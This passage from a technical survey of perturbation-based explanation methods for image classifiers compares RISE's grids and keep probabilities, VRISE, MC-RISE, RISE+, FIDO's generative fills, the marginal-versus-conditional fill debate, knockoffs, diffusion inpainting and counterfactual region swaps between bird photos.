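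Sakowicz's runs hint that images with many objects are harder. The pointing game result varied about twice as much between runs for images with five or more objects as for images with one. Smaller targets may explain part of this difference. With five or more objects, the average box covers 8% of the image, so a slight shift of the peak can turn a hit into a miss.

A very low p also has a drawback, because masks then rarely show a whole object. Sakowicz demonstrated this at p = 0.125 on a goldfish photo, with cells drawn by hand so that each fish had its own. Adding a boundary across the top-scoring fish lowered its score, and another fish then scored highest. He calls this feature slicing. RISE shifts its grid at random, so the boundaries move between masks, but on every mask a boundary still crosses any object larger than a cell. If a fish covers four cells, all four are visible on 6% of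 masks at p = 0.5 and on 0.01% at p = 0.1.

High values of p can mislead in a different way. In Sakowicz's map of a bull mastiff at high p, the lowest scores were on the dog's eyes and snout. The network also associated these features with pugs and Shih Tzus, and its class probabilities must sum to 1, so showing the face shifted some probability to those breeds. At low p, the face no longer scored low. Roughly, the high-p map shows which features distinguish the dog from a pug, while the low-p map shows which features make it look like a bull mastiff at all. A user could reasonably want either map, but one who leaves p at its default hasn't chosen between them.

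Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the image visible. That is a sensible starting range, but the calculation above suggests it is better to compare maps made at two or three keep probabilities. If a region appears only at low p, the model probably has substitutes for it.

### Finer grids and irregular cells

Brunke and colleagues also changed the grid while keeping p = 0.5. In photos of Yorkshire terriers and pugs, going from a 3×3 to a 7×7 grid split one broad bright area into separate peaks on individual dogs. The finer grid made the runs agree less on one photo and more on the other. They found no link between the best grid and object size, and no rule for choosing among converged maps that disagreed.

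Sakowicz tested the combination of grid and keep probability on 200 random ImageNet photos, with 4,000 masks per map. The table shows his results for ordinary RISE on ResNet50. A lower score is better only for deletion.

| Grid | p | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0.25 | 0.112 | 0.630 | 77% |
| 4×4 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 0.628 | 71% |
| 5×5 | 0.25 | 0.101 | 0.641 | 84% |
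| 5×5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.643 | 79% |
| 7×7 | 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.648 | 89% |
| 7×7 | 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.658 | 85% |
| 9×9 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.646 | 90% |
| 9×9 | 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.661 | 86% |

At every grid size, a keep probability of p = 0.25 scores better than the default of 0.5 on deletion and in the pointing game. On insertion, 0.5 scores slightly better on all but the coarsest grid. Finer grids improve the scores in almost every case, with smaller gains after 7×7. The default settings therefore perform reasonably well but are not the best available, and no setting is best on all three tests.

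Sakowicz's main aim was to introduce VRISE, a variant that replaces the square cells with irregular polygons. To make a mask, VRISE scatters points at random over the image and assigns every pixel to its nearest point, which divides the image into Voronoi cells. It then hides a random selection of cells and blurs the edges. Different masks use different sets of points, so the cell boundaries vary between masks. Sakowicz hoped that irregular shapes would follow objects more closely when the cells are large.

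On all 50,000 validation images, VRISE improved ResNet50's deletion score from 0.0988 to 0.0917 and its insertion score from 0.658 to 0.666, but lowered its pointing accuracy from 87.3% to 86.0%. The results for VGG16 were similar. The benefit was clearer with coarse grids. In the 200-photo test with 16 cells, VRISE improved all three scores at both keep probabilities. The shape of the cells therefore matters less than their size.

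VRISE also sets blur independently of cell size. RISE blurs its masks by enlarging a small grid, so larger cells always have softer edges. In a search over 2,352 combinations of VRISE settings, moderately weak blur usually gave better maps than RISE's level, and the amount of blur affected quality far more than the number of sets of points. The search used only two photos, which Sakowicz warns turned out not to be very representative.

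Blur also makes p harder to interpret. Sakowicz dimmed 50 photos evenly and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the correct class to regain its place in 90% of them. A half-dimmed pixel may therefore be effectively visible to the network, although its mask value counts it as half hidden.

A finer grid doesn't reliably improve results on other data. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested three grids on photos of manufactured objects from the MVTec AD dataset, using four networks that classified items as defective or good. The photos were 256×256 pixels, so the cells of an 8×8 grid are 32 pixels wide, which might be too coarse for a scratch or a small hole. The table gives deletion scores.

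| Grid | Images | ViT-Tiny | Swin-Tiny | ResNet18 with attention modules | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 200 | 0.656 | 0.709 | 0.886 | 0.938 |
| 16×16 | 50 | 0.989 | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.960 |
| 32×32 | 50 | 0.914 | 0.795 | 0.839 | 0.939 |

Only ResNet18 did better with the finest grid, and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, did much worse with both finer grids. But the size of these differences is uncertain, because the rows don't all cover the same number of images and each network comes from a single training run. The study's standard setting is 4,000 masks. If every grid used that number, the finer grids were at a disadvantage, because smaller cells give a weaker signal against the same noise. A fair test of resolution would increase the number of masks along with the number of cells.

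Another problem is that ViT-Tiny seems to classify even a blank image as defective, which is understandable because a black area in a product photo looks like damage. Its deletion score of 0.989 means that its confidence averaged 0.989 as pixels were removed until none of the photo was left. On maps of semiconductor wafers, where zero is the normal code for background, RISE with the 8×8 grid had deletion scores between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four types of network. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that the fill may matter more here than the grid.

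### Five fills and five colours

Brunke and colleagues compared five fills: black, mid-grey, white, a heavily blurred copy of the photo, and the value that becomes zero after the network's preprocessing. The last is RISE's own fill and is close to mid-grey. Their blur had a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Weaker blurs in earlier work, with 3 or 5, could leave the object recognizable enough for the network to remain fairly confident in the original class, so they could fail to test the effect of removing the object.

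They used 16,384 masks per map and left out photos whose maps hadn't converged, so the remaining differences are unlikely to be noise. In a photo of a group, changing the fill changed how many people the map highlighted. In a photo of a bird, the map emphasized the left wing with one fill and the feet with another.

The four examples from Brunke and colleagues are good evidence that the fill can change what a map shows. But they were chosen to show a difference, and the paper gives no count across the dataset, so we can't tell how often this happens. Brunke and colleagues would need that count to support their advice to abandon such methods. A map that changes with the fill may also be accurate each time, because painting a bird's wing white changes the photo differently from blurring it, and the network may respond differently too.

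Petsiuk and colleagues describe similar effects when they discuss the deletion and insertion tests. A classifier can classify an oval piece of a photo on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring small regions avoids such sharp shapes, but a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

Hatakeyama and colleagues use the dependence on the fill as a source of information. Their method, MC-RISE, covers each hidden cell with red, green, blue, white or black, chosen at random, and makes a separate map for each colour. The score of a pixel for a given colour is

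E[f | covered with that colour] − E[f | kept]

where f is the model's output. A negative score means that painting the pixel in that colour lowers the model's confidence. If all five colours lower it, the model probably relies on the texture or shape at that spot. If green and blue lower it but red doesn't, the model probably relies on the spot being red, as it did around the rim of a stop sign.

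MC-RISE also helped explain why a network trained on German traffic signs mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". Covering the centre with red would have raised the score for the correct class, and covering it with any colour other than white would have lowered the score for the wrong one. Hatakeyama and colleagues suspect that overexposure had washed out the sign's colour. An ordinary RISE map could have marked the centre as important but couldn't have shown that its white colour was the problem.

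To score these maps, they changed the deletion test so that it covers each pixel with the colour that the map marks as most damaging. For ResNet50 on traffic signs, MC-RISE scored 0.020 against 0.063 for RISE. On ImageNet, where colour matters less, it scored 0.098 against 0.105. The test favours MC-RISE, since a plain RISE map contains no information about which colour to use. Using five colours also leaves less evidence for each one. With 8,000 masks and half of the cells hidden, each colour covers a given cell only about 800 times.

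### Giving less weight to strange images

Qiu and colleagues kept RISE's masks and fill but changed how much each masked image counts. They reasoned that a network's confidence means little when the input looks unlike its training data. Their version, RISE+, multiplies each output by an "inlier score" s between 0 and 1, so the map becomes the sum of

f(masked image) · s(masked image) · mask

over all masks. A second network, trained on the same data, supplies s. It measures how closely an image resembles the nearest of the known classes, on a scale where the original photo gets 1 and a completely grey image gets 0. Training this network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics processors, although using it afterwards is cheap.

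RISE+ improved the deletion score only slightly on ImageNet, from 0.116 to 0.113 for ResNet50 and from 0.113 to 0.112 for VGG16. On PASCAL VOC the scores got worse, rising from 0.187 to 0.212 and from 0.106 to 0.136. RISE+ scored better in every case on a modified deletion test, but that test multiplies the model's confidence by the same inlier score that RISE+ uses to make its maps. The 39 participants in a user study strongly preferred the RISE+ maps, but they judged only photos on which the two methods visibly differed, and their ratings don't measure which map better reflects the classifier.

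RISE+ had its largest gains on the 7.4% of maps that had collapsed to the average mask. For ResNet50 on VOC, pointing accuracy in these cases rose from 53% to 93%. The formula gives a reason to doubt this gain. In a collapsed case, f is nearly the same for every mask, so it drops out as a constant and leaves the sum of s · mask, which is a RISE map of the second network, the anomaly detector. This map shows which regions lead the detector to score the photo as normal. Those regions will often be on the object, so the map looks right, even though the classifier's response was flat and a faithful map of it would be flat too.

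## FIDO and the filling of masked regions with generated content

RISE+ gives less weight to strange-looking images after RISE has produced them. FIDO, a method from *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018), avoids producing them by filling each hidden region with content that fits the rest of the picture. It also searches for good masks, whereas RISE averages over random ones. The search builds on an earlier method that used a much simpler fill.

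### Searching for one mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, treat a single mask as the explanation. Each pixel's mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts all the values together, so unlike RISE the method needs the classifier's gradients. If f is the probability of the class, the search comes in two versions:

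- **Deletion:** minimise f(masked image) + λ · Σ(1 − m). This looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction.
- **Preservation:** minimise −f(masked image) + λ · Σm. This looks for the smallest region that supports the prediction by itself.

The sums run over all pixels, and λ sets the cost of each pixel hidden or kept.

Together, the two searches can distinguish the two dog classifiers from the first section, which had identical Shapley values. If either the face or the tail alone is enough for the model, the deletion search has to hide both, while the preservation search keeps only one. If the model needs both, the deletion search hides only one and the preservation search keeps both. However, when either part is enough, the face and the tail are equally good answers to the preservation search, and its map marks only one of them, whereas Shapley values credit both.

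Searching for a mask also easily finds inputs on which the classifier behaves oddly. With a flat colour as the fill, one mask added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of covering a pole. Another mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. Fong and Vedaldi reduced these artefacts by learning a coarse 28×28 mask, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring values and shifting the image slightly at random during the search. They also preferred a blurred copy of the photo to noise or flat colour, because blur creates fewer sharp edges.

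The resulting masks could expose unexpected cues. In a photo labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and further edits confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce. This may be because some of the training photos for that class seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

But blur often removes too little. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred 2,000 entire photos at the strength Fong and Vedaldi used, and the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. Grey can have the opposite problem. In a photo of a freight car, greying out parts of the background cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still there.

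### How FIDO finds its map

FIDO learns a keep probability θ for every pixel. RISE draws all its masks from one fixed distribution, while FIDO keeps changing the distribution until its masks do what the search asks for. It repeats these steps:

1. Start with θ = 0.5 everywhere. To keep the map smooth, FIDO learns a 56×56 grid of values and enlarges it to the size of the image.
2. Draw a small batch of masks, keeping each pixel with its own probability θ.
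3. For each mask, give the visible pixels to a generative model, which fills the holes.
4. Run the classifier on the filled image and take the log-odds of the class, log(p/(1 − p)), as the score s.
5. Add a penalty for the number of pixels hidden or kept, and adjust θ to lower the average total.

After 300 batches, which take about a minute on one GPU, θ is the map for preservation and 1 − θ is the map for deletion.

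Step 5 needs a trick. A sampled mask value is either 0 or 1, so a tiny change in θ usually leaves the mask unchanged and provides no gradient. FIDO therefore uses a relaxed Bernoulli variable, a smooth stand-in for the coin toss:

z = sigmoid([log(θ/(1 − θ)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a "temperature" that FIDO sets to 0.1. With θ = 0.5 and u = 0.7, z is 0.9998. About 85% of draws at θ = 0.5 land within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so the masks are nearly binary, but z now changes smoothly with θ. This approximation makes the gradient slightly biased. The gradient is also noisy, and Chang and colleagues got poor maps from batches of fewer than four masks.

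The penalties need care. Under the convention that 1 keeps a pixel, they should match Fong and Vedaldi's:

- Deletion: s + λ · Σ(1 − z)
- Preservation: −s + λ · Σz

Chang and colleagues print the two penalties the other way round, even though they define 0 as a dropped pixel. As printed, the deletion loss would reward hiding the whole image, and the preservation loss would reward keeping all of it. Their published maps are compact, so this is probably a notation error. The printed penalties would be right if 1 meant "replaced". *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) reuses FIDO with the right penalties but reverses the sign of the score. Anyone reimplementing the method would do better to derive the signs than to copy them from either paper.

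### Why deletion gave more artefacts

Chang and colleagues tried both the deletion and preservation searches and found more artefacts with deletion, especially when the fill was the mean colour. They suspect that deletion is too easy because a mask can lower the score of one ImageNet class by raising any of the other 999, as adversarial examples can. Preservation has to raise the score of one particular class, which is harder to do with meaningless patterns. They therefore used preservation in the rest of their experiments.

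Agarwal and Nguyen instead favored deletion over preservation. Preservation typically keeps the object and hides the background, so the generator has to invent the scene around it. CA-GAN, the generator behind FIDO's best results, had learned to fill holes in photos and was bad at this. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried it on 50 bird photos, it put feathers and beaks in the background. Hiding the bird instead gave realistic pictures of the background. Their deletion method, MP2-G, starts with nothing hidden and grows the mask until the class probability falls to chance. It scored better than FIDO-CA, the version of FIDO that uses CA-GAN, but it also searches differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing deletion.

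Both criticisms seem right, since deletion exposes the search to weaknesses in the classifier and preservation to weaknesses in the generator. The pasted feathers could also shrink the supporting region, because the classifier needs fewer real bird pixels to stay confident when the generator adds more bird to the image. A compact map may therefore partly reflect what the generator can reconstruct from a few clues.

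### Six fills compared

Chang and colleagues ran FIDO with six fills. The mean colour, random colours and a blurred copy of the photo ignore the visible pixels or use only a crude version of the photo. The other three fills depend on the visible pixels: the average of nearby visible pixels ("local"), a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained to complete images, and CA-GAN.

The table shows two tests on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Lower is better on both. Localisation error is the share of maps whose bounding box fails to match a hand-drawn box around the object. The saliency metric crops the image to the map's bounding box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. It equals log(area of the box) − log(probability of the class), where the area is a fraction of the image and any value below 0.05 is raised to 0.05.

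| Map | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| FIDO, mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |

Of the six versions of FIDO, FIDO-CA has the best saliency metric and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues expected something like this, because a few small regions can be enough for the classifier without outlining the object. The last row is more worrying, because a box drawn in the middle of every photo without using the classifier has a better saliency metric than five of the six versions.

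Another test used 1,971 images to measure the share of each map that lay outside the object's bounding box. Chang and colleagues treat this share as a measure of artefacts, and FIDO-CA had the smallest. But the share also includes real evidence from the background. In their photo of a tench (a fish), the map marked the surrounding net, which they consider relevant to the prediction.

For the pixel-removal test, Chang and colleagues took 1,533 correctly classified images and replaced pixels in order of importance, counting how many it took to lower the score by a given amount. FIDO-CA needed the fewest, but it had an advantage because CA-GAN also generated the replacement pixels. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that FIDO with the local or VAE fill also beat the simpler fills under the same test. The better results are therefore not limited to maps made with CA-GAN, but the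 ranking might still change in a test with grey or blurred pixels, since the local and VAE fills also depend on the surroundings. The saliency metric is better evidence because it involves no fill, although it rewards small regions that keep the class recognisable, which is close to what preservation optimises.

Generated content didn't help much without FIDO's search. To add CA-GAN to Fong and Vedaldi's method, Chang and colleagues first had to threshold the continuous mask into a binary one. On 1,000 images, the saliency metric (lower is better) ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, compared with −0.092 for FIDO-CA and 0.763 for FIDO with blur.

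Agarwal and Nguyen tested removal more directly by hiding the bird in 1,000 photos. A classifier still recognised the species in 26.4% of photos when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out, 8.9% when the generator replaced it and 4.4% when they used random noise. Cruder fills can therefore remove at least as much information as generated content, so the case for generated content depends on its realism.

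### True to the model or true to the data

A generated fill also changes what the scores mean. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with the model f(x) = x1, which takes two features but uses only the first. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

The table gives the model's average output under three fills. The first sets hidden features to zero. The second, a marginal fill, draws them from the data regardless of the visible features. The third, a conditional fill, draws them based on the visible features, as an ideal generator would.

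| Visible features | Zero fill | Marginal fill | Conditional fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of x1, x2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Under the conditional fill, revealing x2 first raises the output from 0.5 to 1, because x2 determines x1. Revealing x2 after x1 doesn't change the output. The average increase is 0.25, so x2 gets the same attribution as x1 even though the model doesn't use x2.

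With an ideal generator, keeping either x1 or x2 alone is enough to hold the output at 1. Both choices satisfy the preservation objective equally well, so FIDO could return a map that marks only the unused feature.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that an explanation of a model should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. Setting one input doesn't change the others, so the hidden inputs should follow their usual distribution, as in the marginal fill. In their experiments on linear models, marginal fills come much closer to the correct scores. But these experiments don't independently support the argument, because the paper defines the correct score as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what a marginal fill gives for a linear model.

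Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional fills. The copied-feature example illustrates their main argument. A second model, g(x) = x2, gives the same output as f on every input that ever occurs. Zero and marginal fills give the two models opposite explanations because they test the models on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. A conditional fill gives both models the same explanation.

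The choice between marginal and conditional fills matters when someone wants to hide what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to changes in the "sex" input. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. With marginal fills, the importance of sex fell to zero, while conditional fills gave similar explanations for both networks. The marginal result accurately shows which input the network uses, but an auditor checking whether decisions still follow sex through other features would find the conditional result more useful.

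Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right fill depends on the question, and they give an example for each side. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. In their test on loan data, changing the features that marginal fills ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. (They changed each feature to its mean in a linear model, so this was bound to happen.)

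Chen and colleagues' other example is a biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug, and cares little which of several correlated genes one model used. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional fills recovered more of the 40 than marginal fills did. However, marginal fills also did well when they switched to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional fill took six hours.

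Chen and colleagues' answer seems right, but it didn't end the dispute. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that Janzing and colleagues address only the engineer's question of what causes the model's output, not the scientist's question of what causes the outcome in the world. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both fills, including that conditional fills require a second model of how the features are related.

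That second model, the generator, can be wrong. Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, built five artificial datasets of moving bodies and other sequences for which they could calculate the correct Shapley values. Generated fills improved the explanations only when the generator had learned the relations between features accurately. The choice of fill mattered less than whether they grouped the features by joint, by time window or by both. They didn't test photos, but a generator for photos has to learn the relations between far more features.

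A generator may not be the best way to approximate a conditional average. Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict the classifier's output directly from a partly hidden input. On handwritten digits, this network's mean squared error was 0.012, against 0.026 for a generator and 0.045 for marginal fills. However, the network can't provide a filled image for a person to inspect.

### When the generator puts the object back

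In the copied-feature example, hiding x1 alone has no effect because the conditional fill restores it. Something similar happens in photos. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) combined LIME with LaMa, a newer and better image-filling network. LIME's superpixels often leave thin slivers of an object visible at its edges. In one photo, LaMa used these slivers to redraw the three rose hips that the mask had hidden. Widening the mask by a few pixels hid the slivers too, and LaMa then filled the space with background.

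Realism scores don't detect this failure. Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to filled images with its responses to the originals, so lower scores mean more realistic fills. LaMa scored 6.7 and LIME's usual flat colours scored 30.5. DeepFill, the family of generators that includes CA-GAN, scored 56.5, worse than the flat colours. A generator that redrew every hidden object perfectly would score close to zero, even though it would be useless for measuring importance.

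On 100 photos, with each map scored at its best threshold, filling masked regions with LaMa instead of flat colours improved the average saliency metric from −1.625 to −1.766. Widening the masks by three pixels improved it further to −1.816, but widening them by eight gave −1.692, worse than with no widening. These differences are small compared with the variation between photos, whose scores typically lay about 0.55 from the median. The maps made with LaMa also agreed slightly less between runs. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is because the content filled into a hidden superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

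Popescu and colleagues argue more generally that a fill that resembles the original too closely produces false negatives, meaning relevant pixels that get no credit. They propose filling with knockoffs, which statisticians developed to decide which variables matter. A knockoff is an artificial version of the data that adds no information about the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must also leave the overall distribution unchanged. Within these constraints, knockoffs should differ from the originals as much as possible.

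One study used knockoffs as the fill in FIDO and tested them only on handwritten digits. With preservation and a threshold of 0.5, the average saliency metric was −0.391 for knockoffs, −0.334 for a VAE and −0.228 for plain background. The best fill varied by digit, however, with knockoffs doing best on 0, 1, 3 and 8 and the VAE on 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Some knockoffs looked like another example of the same digit, so their maps failed to show what would have to change.

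In the copied-feature example, x2 equals x1. For a knockoff to be valid, swapping only x1 must leave the distribution unchanged, so the knockoff of x1 must also equal x2, which makes it identical to the original. Neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other, which suggests that a valid knockoff of an image can differ only slightly from it. The knockoffs that turned a 3 into an 8 were probably useful because they violated the swap condition and acted as a second image.

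### Filling with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps, produce the most realistic content but are slow. Lindl and colleagues rejected them because LIME needs about 1,000 filled images per explanation. Recent work with diffusion models therefore tends to replace a few whole regions. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to remove or replace objects and backgrounds in drone photos. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to look for backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. It replaces one image segment at a time and checks whether the prediction changes.

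Besides being slow, diffusion models can fill random masks poorly. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses Stable Diffusion to evaluate attribution maps, reports that the model has difficulty filling scattered single pixels and can't generate some fine-grained classes. When more than half of the image is missing, it often adds a new object of the class named in its prompt. RISE hides about half of the image in every mask, and FIDO starts its search by hiding half of it in small scattered cells, so both would often bring the model close to these limits.

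## Swapping regions between two images to change the predicted class

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) fills a hidden region with part of another photo, whereas FIDO fills it with generated content that suits the rest of the picture. Given one image that a network assigns to class A and another that it assigns to class B, the method looks for the fewest regions of the first that must be replaced with regions of the second before the network predicts B. When the first image shows a crested auklet and the second a red-faced cormorant, it selects the beak.

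### Why A and not B

A random-mask map such as RISE's shows what supported class A, but that may not explain why the network chose A over another class. In an example from *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020), the evidence for "truck" includes the wheels, headlights and flatbed, but only the flatbed explains why the vehicle isn't a car. The problem is worst for similar classes. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested five relatives of Grad-CAM and found that most marked largely the same pixels for a network's two most probable classes.

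Explaining why a model predicted A and not B doesn't require a swap. A RISE score is an average of the model's output, so using the probability of A minus that of B as the output gives the map for A minus the map for B. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do something similar with visual concepts instead of pixels. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, several concepts raised the scores of both breeds, so the effects of those concepts partly cancelled. Unlike a swap, a difference map shows only what in the image favours A, and not what would favour B in its place.

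For example, suppose a network adds up evidence from three cells in each photo. Each cell has two numbers, its evidence for auklet and its evidence for cormorant.

| Cell | First photo | Second photo |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Beak | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Wing | 2, 1 | 1, 3 |

The classifier labels the first photo "auklet", with a score of 9 against 7 for "cormorant". Hiding the bird's body lowers the auklet score more than hiding any other region, so an attribution map for "auklet" ranks the body first. However, swapping the bodies between the two photos leaves the scores unchanged, while swapping the beaks changes the prediction to "cormorant", with a score of 9 against 8 for "auklet".

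### The edit and the search

Goyal and colleagues swap regions inside the network, not in the photo. They split the network into a feature extractor f, which turns an image into a grid of cells, and a classifier g, which turns the grid into class probabilities. For VGG16 trained on CUB, a collection of photos of 200 bird species, the grid has 7×7 cells, each holding 512 numbers. The edited grid is

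m·f(first image) + (1 − m)·P·f(second image)

where m has one entry per cell, 1 to keep it and 0 to replace it. (The paper uses a gate a = 1 − m, in which 1 means "replace".) P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the cells of the second image so that any of them can go into any position.

The aim is to find the m with the fewest zeros that makes g predict B. Checking every combination is impractical, since there are about 2.8 million ways to swap just two cells. The method therefore searches greedily:

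1. Run f once on each image.
2. Try every cell of the second image in every position of the first, which takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 runs of g.
3. Keep the swap that gives B the highest probability.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until B is more probable than A.

This search can miss the smallest edit, for example when two cells have an effect only if both change.

On handwritten digits, the prediction changed after 2.67 swaps on average. On bird photos, it took 5.3 swaps when the target species was the one most similar to the original, and 7.4 when the target was random. About 97% of the selected regions lay on the bird. The swaps could also help to explain errors. The network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird in a photo where the red wing spot was hard to see, and the best swap towards the correct class copied in a red spot.

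### How much the second image matters

Goyal and colleagues checked whether the first swap still replaced the same cell when they changed the second image. It did in 78% of cases when the new image showed the same class, and in 42% when it showed a different one. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that the choice of image within a class hardly matters. That seems too strong, because the 78% measures only where the first swap goes, not what it copies or how many more swaps follow.

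*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) gives evidence that the choice of class B photo matters. When the search could take cells from several class B photos at once, the average number of swaps on CUB fell from 5.5 to 3.5. A single random photo evidently often lacks the most useful part, perhaps because the bird is facing the wrong way. In the three-cell example, if the second bird's beak were hidden, the search would have to swap the wing instead.

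The 42% is well above the 2% expected if two cells were picked at random from 49. The bird fills only part of the grid, which makes chance matches more likely, but the method still seems to choose the same spot fairly often whatever the alternative class.

Even with both photos fixed, several equally small edits may change the predicted class. In the example, swapping the wings works as well as swapping the beaks. The method returns only one of these edits, so a user who sees only the beak swap could wrongly conclude that the wing doesn't matter.

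### Wings for heads

Two other one-cell swaps also change the prediction in this example. One puts the second bird's beak where the first bird's wing was, and the other puts the second bird's wing where the first bird's beak was. Both also put cormorant ahead by 9 to 8, because the network adds up the cells regardless of position.

Real networks can behave similarly. ResNet50 ends by averaging its cells and applying a linear layer. If f stops just before that average, a swap changes the gap between B and A by the effect of removing one cell plus the effect of adding the other. To close the gap fastest, the search should remove the first image's strongest evidence for A over B and add the second image's strongest evidence for B over A, even if the two cells show different parts of the bird.

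The swapped regions often show different body parts. In one example from Goyal and colleagues, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. They report that the two regions shared a labelled body part only 20% of the time, and Vandenhende and colleagues got 8.3% when they reran the method.

The edited grid may also be one that no real image would produce, such as one showing a bird with two beaks. It is then out of distribution for g, even though every cell came from a real photo. The paper illustrates its swaps with composite photos, some badly misaligned, but the search never runs the network on these composites. A swap that changes the prediction when made in the grid might not change it when made in the photo.

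A cell also does not correspond neatly to a patch of the photo. Each cell in the VGG16 network that Vandenhende and colleagues used can draw on an area 212 pixels wide, in a photo 224 pixels wide, so a cell centred on the beak may carry information about the rest of the bird. For ResNet50 the area is 299 pixels wide, which is wider than the photo. Taking ResNet50's cells from an earlier layer cut the number of swaps from 8.0 to 3.2.

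### Matching the parts

Vandenhende and colleagues add a term that favours swaps between similar parts. A second network describes each cell i of the first image by a list of numbers uᵢ, and each cell j of the second image by vⱼ. The match between them is

match(i, j) = exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/0.1) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·vₖ/0.1)

where the sum runs over all cells of the second image. The search then picks the swap with the highest value of

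log(probability of B) + 0.4 · log(match)

The second network learned from unlabeled images. The bird classifier's own features worked much worse for matching, because the classifier has learned to separate different kinds of beak, while matching requires all beaks to have similar features.

The table shows the effect of each change for VGG16 on CUB. "Same part" is the share of swaps in which both cells contain the same labelled body part.

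| Version | Same part | Swaps needed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several second images | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, testing only the best-matching 10% of pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The 35% rate is an underestimate because the measure assigns each part to the single cell that contains its labelled point, and so misses some good matches. The remaining failures tend to involve unusual-looking birds or photos that cut off the distinguishing part.

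Matching on its own raises the number of swaps needed to change the network's prediction from 5.5 to 6.8, so the mismatched swaps did change it faster. Vandenhende and colleagues say that their explanations remain faithful because the matching term doesn't alter the network's predictions. This is true of each swap they show, but the term affects which swaps they show, favouring those that make sense to people. Someone checking the network for weaknesses might prefer to know that putting a head in place of a wing can change its prediction.

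In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) restrict swaps further, because two matching cells can both show background. They outline the bird or dog with a segmentation model and allow swaps only within the outline. For ResNet50 on CUB, this reduced the average number of swaps from 3.2 to 3.0, but the share of swaps joining the same body part also fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.1%. Almost all swaps on birds already fell on the animal, so there was little room for improvement. Their method also gives the segmentation model the labelled body parts as prompts, and two of their three measures use the same labels.

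Adding the restrictions to the original method reduced the number of swaps from 3.5 to 3.0. The restricted search had fewer options but found smaller edits, which suggests that the original greedy search often misses the smallest one.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

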